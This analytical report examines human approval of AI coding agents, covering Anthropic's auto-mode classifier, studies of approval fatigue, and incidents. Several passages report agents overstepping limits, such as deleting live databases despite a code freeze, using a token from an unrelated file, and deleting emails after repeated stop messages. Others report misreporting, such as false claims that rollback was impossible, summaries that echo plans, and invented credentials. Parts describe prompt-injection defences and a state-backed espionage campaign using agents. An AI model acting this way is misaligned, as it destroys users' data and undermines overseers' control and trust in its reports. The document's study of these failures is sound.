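Most of the data on individual prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a language model replaces the person at the prompt and labels each proposed action as allowed or blocked. Under the older arrangement, users approve 97 per cent of prompts for a single action, such as a shell command. They reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presents.

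Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

Auto mode also caught nearly everything the testers caught. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If testers had also reviewed the commands auto mode allowed, the number of commands caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

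Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester received only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

Anthropic then examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto-mode sessions.

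The company was justifying a product change, so it had an interest in these results. The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing by approving a destructive command. The real sessions were not a random sample, and the two percentages depend on what else the safety systems flag. If these systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm falls even though the amount of harm does not. The tester study is stronger evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands. Even if people stopped three times as many destructive commands when working on their own code, they would stop about 41 per cent, less than half the share the classifier stopped.

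### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000 prompts

Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and approve 97 per cent. They reject 300. If they catch dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, only one or two of those 300 rejections stop a dangerous command. The table adds the classifier, assuming it blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, as it did in a separate test.

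| | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Dangerous commands let through | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Harmless actions stopped | about 299 | about 40 |

These rates come from different groups. The 97 per cent describes ordinary users, the catch rates come from the paid study, and the 0.4 per cent comes from the work of Anthropic employees. The number of dangerous commands is an assumption, so the table gives only a rough sense of scale.

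Even a perfect reviewer, who refused only the ten dangerous commands out of 10,000, would approve 99.9 per cent. The shop could test whether its employees read the screen by occasionally inserting a refund request that they should refuse.

The other 299 rejections may still have been useful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 per cent said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it is about to run a risky command. Many people may use the prompt mainly to steer the agent, which a classifier that looks only for danger would not do for them.

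### Habit and misplaced trust

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many prompts. Either could produce the testers' results, and other studies help distinguish both from laziness.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or misread the evidence when they had it. Likewise, an employee who reads the customer's name and confirms the amount on the refund request is checking it, but may not be checking anything that would expose a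 mistake.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over time, across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell. Nobody measured the quality of the agents' work, so the reviewers may have become less attentive, or they may have learned that the work was getting better. Even at the end, most reviews did not result in approval. People seem to scrutinise a finished piece of code much more than a request to run a command.

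Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve without close review (70 per cent) than those who knew of none (43 per cent). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

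Some of the inattention is a reasonable response to bad prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

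### How the classifier gate works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Some actions run without any check. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later.
2. Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and the launch of a subagent, goes to the classifier. A fast pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
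3. If the fast pass objects, the model considers the same material again, this time with written reasoning.
4. If it still objects, the harness withholds the action. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the run ends.

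The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. This precaution is sensible if an agent can choose an action first and justify it afterward. Removing tool results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

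It also removes facts, so in the refund pipeline a gate of this design would receive the customer's complaint and the payment call, but not the order record with the purchase date. The gate could stop an agent that tried to refund the wrong customer's order, but probably not one that acted on the subagent's mistake.

In a test of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The difficult part of the classifier's job is therefore judging what the person authorised, which is the central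 question in the third view.

Delegation makes that question harder. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instructions appear where the user's message normally would, so every task looks as if a person had asked for it. The classifier therefore checks each task when the main agent delegates it, and can block it. It also reviews the subagent's actions when the result comes back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

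Outside firms have tested the gate against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. In another test, attacks hidden in web pages and other material never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this result is weak evidence about the gate.

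In auto mode, nobody approves individual commands, and the classifier's output is often the last step before a command takes effect. The user exercises authority instead through the original request, any later messages and the settings that define trusted places and forbidden actions. Anthropic wrote the fixed part of the classifier's instructions for interpreting these, and it made auto mode the default. A defender of the third view can still say that the user authorised these actions by working in auto mode, but Anthropic largely wrote the terms of that standing permission.

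Anthropic calls the switch to the classifier "arguably a regression" for users who really do examine every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Permissions that people set and forget

Many users had stopped deciding on each action before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and that another 43 per cent have rules that amount to nearly the same thing, such as permission to run any Python code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62 per cent had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with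 the checks off.

Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

Better rules might help, since a person can think about them calmly in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading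 private data.

People who judged every action themselves blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, compared with 54 per cent in the group with the model and only 40 per cent in the group with rules. The rules were rarely the problem, because participants had set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt.

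When prompted, people who had set rules approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that judged every action. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the study cannot establish this because each person's rules determined which prompts they received. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence of actual control.

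In the group with the model, it referred every unrequested action to a person, but people still approved 46 per cent of them. Any gate that refers doubtful actions to a person could fail in the same way.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference, which is a problem for systems that learn preferences from past clicks. Cheng and Cheng suggest that an agent might act alone after repeated approvals, but if those approvals came from fatigue, the agent would gain permanent permission because the person was tired. Salerno and colleagues also want systems to distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent told not to delete a folder with one command may try to delete it with another.

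### Whether the software obeys the answer

Even a person who reads carefully and answers correctly decides nothing if the answer doesn't change what the software does. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They gave three models 100 customer-service cases each, involving actions such as cancelling an order. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and checked the resulting records instead of the agent's account of them.

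None of the 300 rejected actions took place. Seven of the 300 approvals were not fully carried out. In one case, a customer had approved two cancellations, and the agent carried out one and then asked again about the other. In some of the others, the agent had a better reason for not finishing, such as a price difference that it disclosed before going further.

The surrounding software caused more trouble than the models did. In Google's agent toolkit, when a person approved two parallel cancellations in one reply, only one went through. This happened in all three tasks with all three models. In another toolkit, CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions were never carried out after a pause, because the software saved the approval but did not resume the step waiting for it. None of the 672 rejected actions were carried out.

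Rejecting an action did not always stop it in published workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting online services. The researchers could directly compare approval and rejection in 59 workflows, and four of these carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three did not check which answer the person had given: one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but recorded the status as "Approved".

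The researchers chose cases likely to reveal problems, so these numbers do not estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use. They do show that an approval button and a log entry do not prove that a person controlled the action. The shop can easily test its own gate by rejecting a simulated refund and checking whether the payment call still goes out.

In a further test with simulated bank transfers, a user approved one transfer, then withdrew that approval in a message before the transfer was made and approved another. The agent software Agno still made the first transfer, because it acted on the old approval before processing the message. A "withdraw" button therefore has to cancel the pending approval, not just add a message to the conversation.

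### What a reviewer needs to see

Better approval prompts help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

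Each participant used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

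Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The last prompt added a statement of what the action would do, for instance that the file came from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. This may have helped further, but with 20 people per prompt, the difference from the full log could be due to chance. The statement made no difference for harm that depended on a chain of steps.

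Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45 per cent of the harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two groups judged different requests, and the volunteers had only 12, half of them harmful. An employee who handles hundreds of sound refunds for each bad one is more like the testers.

More explanation can also make people overconfident in an agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In a test with 12 people, the new version helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

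In the same way, a well-written account of how the agent checked eligibility could make the shop's employee more confident in the subagent's mistake.

### Is the plan a better place to ask?

People rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single commands, which suggests that they engage much more with plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, appears once, and concerns things the user has opinions about. But a rejection may mean only that the user wanted a different method. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so its figures do not show that people catch more harm at the planning stage.

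*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review directly by having 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a payment. Some could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither.

People often trusted plans that were plausible but flawed. One plan combined two actions in a single step, which caused the agent to miss a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan as written got a correct result, and only 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it did. On average, editing made the plans slightly worse, mainly because people changed plans that were already perfect.

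In another task, the plan was correct but the agent chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Reviewing the plan could not have revealed this mistake or the misread purchase date. About 22 per cent of people succeeded when they could intervene during the work, compared with about 5 per cent when they could not.

Agents also depart from their plans, and users may not find out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, so people have to judge its actions while it works. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did this and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. That review often includes reading the agent's own summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with the logs of 5,851 real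 coding sessions and found that they mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Someone who approves a plan and then reads only the summary may therefore believe that the agent followed it.

Plan approval is still the better use of a person's attention for questions of purpose and method, such as whether a customer's complaint calls for a refund. Developers step in most often on these questions, and a classifier has little basis for answering them. But an approved plan needs later checks that don't depend on the same person staying alert. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of the plan and again for the finished code change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers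 wanted a similar pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous.

In the refund pipeline, a manager could approve the procedure once and leave the date check to a program. An employee would then receive only the cases a program cannot settle, such as an old purchase that the customer says was faulty. With fewer requests, the employee would have time to examine each one, but might not do so. In Yan's results, people approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had singled out for them.

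## Where the decision lay in reported incidents

Researchers designed nearly all the tests described so far, so they knew which action was bad and could often rerun the test. When an agent does damage in ordinary use, the public evidence is usually a post by the person who lost something and a statement from a company whose software was involved. These accounts are partial, and their authors often have a reputation to protect. They also show which step people call the decision when they have something at stake.

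### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this order of events:

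1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch.
3. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
4. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
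5. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The last step before it was the request, and Railway's software checked only whether the token was valid. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that an ordinary deployment script would have received the same response. A commit-time check would have found no live grant covering this deletion, because nobody at PocketOS had asked for one.

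Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, the web page for managing projects. When a program sent the request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, which moves the commit boundary two days later. That delay would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

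The step that settled the outcome is harder to identify. The choice to delete a volume is the obvious candidate, but the agent could not have acted on it without the token. If the agent had found no token, it might have asked for help or tried another way.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and confirms that the listed rules match Cursor's published instructions and the project's own settings. No such evidence supports the agent's claim that it guessed, and the steering experiments described earlier are a reason to be wary of that claim.

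On the third view, nobody decided to delete the database. Crane had authorised changes to web addresses, but the token allowed far more. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment, and that this token had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

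A narrower token might not have saved the database. If the web addresses belonged to the live system, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the data. To prevent this, Railway would have to limit tokens to particular operations, which is one of the changes Crane demands.

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later post. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, but Crane argues that rules in a prompt are only advice to the model, so the systems an agent calls have to enforce them. Abdelwahab puts more blame on the agent, which "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", while admitting that Railway's own interface needed to change. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their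 data*.

Railway recovered the data by 27 April, so the loss was reversible, though neither Crane nor the agent had any evidence of that at the time. Meanwhile, PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and rental firms had spent the Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

### A freeze that the software did not enforce

In an earlier incident, in July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database despite orders not to change anything. The software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent, which was made by Replit, a company whose platform lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reports.

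The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. But the rollback worked, according to a later post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces. An owner who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data, so information about recovery should come from the database service, not from the agent that caused the loss.

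On the third view, the deletion is an unusually clear case of an act without authority, because Lemkin had not approved it and had forbidden changes in general. On the last-step view, the decision lay in the database command, which went through because the freeze was an instruction to the model and did not restrict its tools.

There is very little evidence about which earlier step determined the outcome. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model can produce that sentence because people write such things after accidents, so the quote does not help identify the step.

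Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data whatever the agent's reason for running the command, because the agent would have destroyed only test data. The planning mode addresses the freeze more directly, because if the harness withholds every tool that can make a change, the user no longer depends on the model to remember the freeze. Both changes are to Replit's software, and Lemkin and Masad also placed the blame there. Lemkin's posts accuse Replit by name, and Masad offered a refund.

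### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

Amazon responded very differently when the Financial Times reported in February 2026 on an outage at its cloud business, AWS. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system customers use to examine their costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon published a reply the day after the report.

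| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Somebody had misconfigured a role, which gave too much access |
| How far it reached | A 13-hour interruption to one system | One service in one of 39 regions, with no enquiries from customers |
| Whether AI mattered | Employees called the outages foreseeable results of letting agents work alone | The same thing could happen with any tool or by hand |
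| A second incident | Employees described an earlier one with another Amazon AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than they appear to. The newspaper's sources say that Kiro chose the deletion, and Amazon's reply does not deny it. Amazon says that the engineer's overly broad permissions let the deletion take effect, and the newspaper also reports that the permissions were too broad.

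Amazon's comparison with other tools is right about the permission, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But the deletion also required a decision to use that permission. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would have to show that an engineer facing the same problem would probably have chosen to rebuild the environment too.

The phrase "user error" could also refer to more than one mistake. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If an administrator had set up the role, the engineer who ran Kiro would take the blame for someone else's configuration, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

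It is also unclear what the engineer authorised. Amazon points out that Kiro asks for permission before acting unless the user changes that setting, but the newspaper's sources describe engineers who let an agent resolve a problem "without intervention". The engineer may have approved the deletion at a prompt, or a standing permission may have covered it. On the third view, approving the prompt would be a decision to delete the environment, while granting the standing permission would only be a decision to let Kiro work unsupervised.

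AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers in these incidents did not need that approval. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, along with staff training. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. That inference is a little too quick, because peer review is also a sensible protection against user error. A more practical worry is that a colleague who confirms only that an engineer may work on a live system will not learn that the agent plans to delete it.

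In March 2026, Amazon described another incident, this time on its shopping site, in which a person made the harmful change. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company again attributed the outage to user error, and to systems that let the error affect more than it should have, and it later updated its internal guidance. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

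This case most resembles the wrong refund. The engineer made the change and had the right to make it, so the decision was the engineer's under both the last-step view and the third view. The false information came from an earlier step, and the tool may have reported the wiki accurately. If the tool had shown the wiki page's age next to its advice, the engineer would have had a reason to check.

### An instruction that may have been lost

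Another kind of failure may explain why an OpenClaw agent started deleting emails without approval in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked the agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's posts, describes a screenshot of the next few minutes. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the computer running the agent and shut down its processes. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

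According to Yue, the large inbox triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation to save space, and the instruction to wait disappeared in the process. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which fits this explanation because a small inbox would be much less likely to trigger compaction.

This is still an inference, because the screenshot shows the agent's commands and Yue's messages but not the shortened conversation. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's settings, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one and had not figured that part out. The agent may also have kept Yue's instruction and failed to follow it. The exact input to the model after compaction would settle the question. TechCrunch could not independently verify the events it reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw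 agent ran amok*, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that they never happened.

If Yue is right, the harness determined the outcome when it shortened the conversation, before the model chose to delete anything. An investigator who read only the agent's commands would blame the model for ignoring an instruction it no longer had. Under the third view, there was no authorization in either case, because Yue had explicitly withheld it.

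On the last-step view, the incident had hundreds of commit boundaries, one for each message, and a working stop command could have saved the remaining messages. OpenClaw had a stop command. According to a post reproduced by PC Gamer, the agent aborts its work if the user sends just the word "stop". Yue sent the word with others, so the command failed. In tests by Deng and colleagues, Agno had a similar weakness with withdrawn approvals.

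A better safeguard would operate outside the conversation, where compaction could not affect it. The harness could hold every deletion until Yue approved it, or the agent could have access to the mail without the right to delete it. To remedy the problem, the agent saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get explicit approval first. A saved rule is less likely to disappear than a message in a long conversation, but the model still has to follow it.

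Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the agent's success with the test inbox. That seems partly fair. A small inbox could show that the agent followed the instruction, but not that the instruction would remain in effect throughout a much larger job.

### A campaign with a few human approvals

In at least three of these incidents, an agent took a destructive action that no person had approved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who gave agents far more freedom but deliberately kept certain approvals for themselves. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

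Anthropic estimates that agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimates that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours and an operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the agents worked for 2 to 6 hours and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. Anthropic inferred this division of labour from the use of its own model, so it could have missed work that the operators did elsewhere.

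The third view fits this campaign better than it fits any of the deletions. Because the operators had set the goal, knew what each approval would start, and wanted the result, even a short review could be a real decision.

Even so, the operators relied on what the agents reported. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check the results. An operator who skipped this would have approved the next stage based on a false report, as the employee did with "eligible".

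The approvals also came at points that suited the attackers. An operator approved the final selection of data only after agents had searched the victim's databases. The harm to the victim had begun with that access, so the last chance to prevent it came well before the last human approval. Under the second view, the decision would lie even earlier, in the choice of target, because an organisation the operators never selected was not at risk from this campaign.

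The operators are just as responsible for the campaign even though they did only a tenth to a fifth of the work, because the agents did the rest pursuing the operators' goal.

### The incidents compared

The table shows where the decision would lie under each view. The last column lists the earlier choices included under the fourth view.

| Incident | Last step before the effect | Step that settled the outcome | Step where a person authorised it | Earlier choices that contributed |
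|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The deletion request to Railway | Probably the choice to delete a volume, or finding the token | None: Crane had permitted only changes to web addresses | A token with full access, and deletion without a delay |
| Replit | The command to the live database | Unknown | None: the freeze forbade changes | An agent for development with access to live data |
| Amazon's Kiro | The deletion of the environment | Probably Kiro's choice to delete and recreate it | Unclear: either a prompt or a standing permission | A role with too much access, and no second approver |
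| Amazon's shopping site | The engineer's change | Probably the AI tool's advice | The engineer's change | An outdated wiki, and systems that let the error spread |
| OpenClaw | Each deletion command | Possibly the compaction | None: Yue had told the agent to wait | The right to delete mail, and a test on a small inbox only |
| Espionage campaign | The agents' actions after each approval | Probably the choice of target | The operators' approvals | A system that left most of the work to agents |

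Approval fatigue explains little about the deletions at PocketOS, at Replit and in Yue's inbox, where no tired person clicked "approve". In each case the agent had working access, and the system it called required no further permission. Better approval screens would have helped only if something had first forced the agent to stop and ask.

In the same three incidents, people had told the agent not to do what it did. Cursor's instructions ruled out destructive commands, Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Yue had asked the agent to wait. These restrictions were all text for the model to follow, and none changed what the agent's tools could do. This supports the last-step view's advice to enforce such restrictions in software, even for someone who thinks the decision came earlier.

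The second view has the weakest evidence in these cases. Most entries in its column are marked "probably" or "possibly" because the accounts describe single runs, and the agents' explanations cannot replace reruns. The view may still be right about where these failures began, but nobody can confirm this from what the parties have published.

After the incidents, Railway added a delay, Replit separated its databases and Amazon required a second reviewer. Each company repaired what it could fix quickly, which need not be what caused the damage. A company can change its own permissions within days, but it may have no way to change a model that another company trained. The repairs are therefore weaker evidence for the fourth view than they seem.

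The parties also did not assign blame consistently. Crane blamed suppliers, and Amazon blamed a user's access instead of its own agent. Masad and Yue accepted fault, although both could have blamed a model that had not followed a plain instruction.

These incidents are a selected sample, because people hear about an agent's mistake when it is sudden, visible and easy to describe, like the deletion of a whole database. Press reports from autumn 2026 follow the same pattern. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished television season.

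Larger collections have a similar problem. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but it can include only cases that came to light, and Cyera sells security products for AI systems. Such a list cannot show how often agents fail or which safeguards work best without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong or a gate stopped the agent in time.

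The sample probably also exaggerates the share of failures in which nobody gave approval. An unauthorised deletion is obvious to its victim within minutes, but a wrong refund with a valid approval looks like any other refund, so the shop might never find out.

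## Which step the law treats as the decision, and who answers for it

The wrong refund harmed only the shop. Suppose the subagent had instead misread a recent purchase date as an old one and reported "not eligible", and the employee had confirmed the refusal. The customer would have a reason to complain, and might have extra legal rights if software had made the decision. In the EU, these rights come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. To apply it, a court has to determine which step was the decision and whether a person took part in it.

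The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, did this in December 2023 in a case about credit scores.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

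Hesse's data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision. *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (Noguera, 2024) says companies had generally assumed that Article 22 did not apply if a person took the final step, as a bank employee had done here. That assumption is close to the third view, which places the decision where a person authorises the action.

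The court did not accept it. Article 22 has three conditions, and the score met them all:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include any act that significantly affects a person, even the calculation of a score.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score, and nobody disputed this.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

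The score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

The court also reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Nobody would have to give her the explanation that the GDPR is meant to guarantee, and companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

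The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

### What is wrong with "draws strongly"

SCHUFA's argument has some force, since one bank may reject an applicant whom another accepts with the same score. Under the ruling, the score would be a decision at a bank that follows it closely but might not be one at a bank that treats it as a minor factor. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use its scores, which it may be unable to observe.

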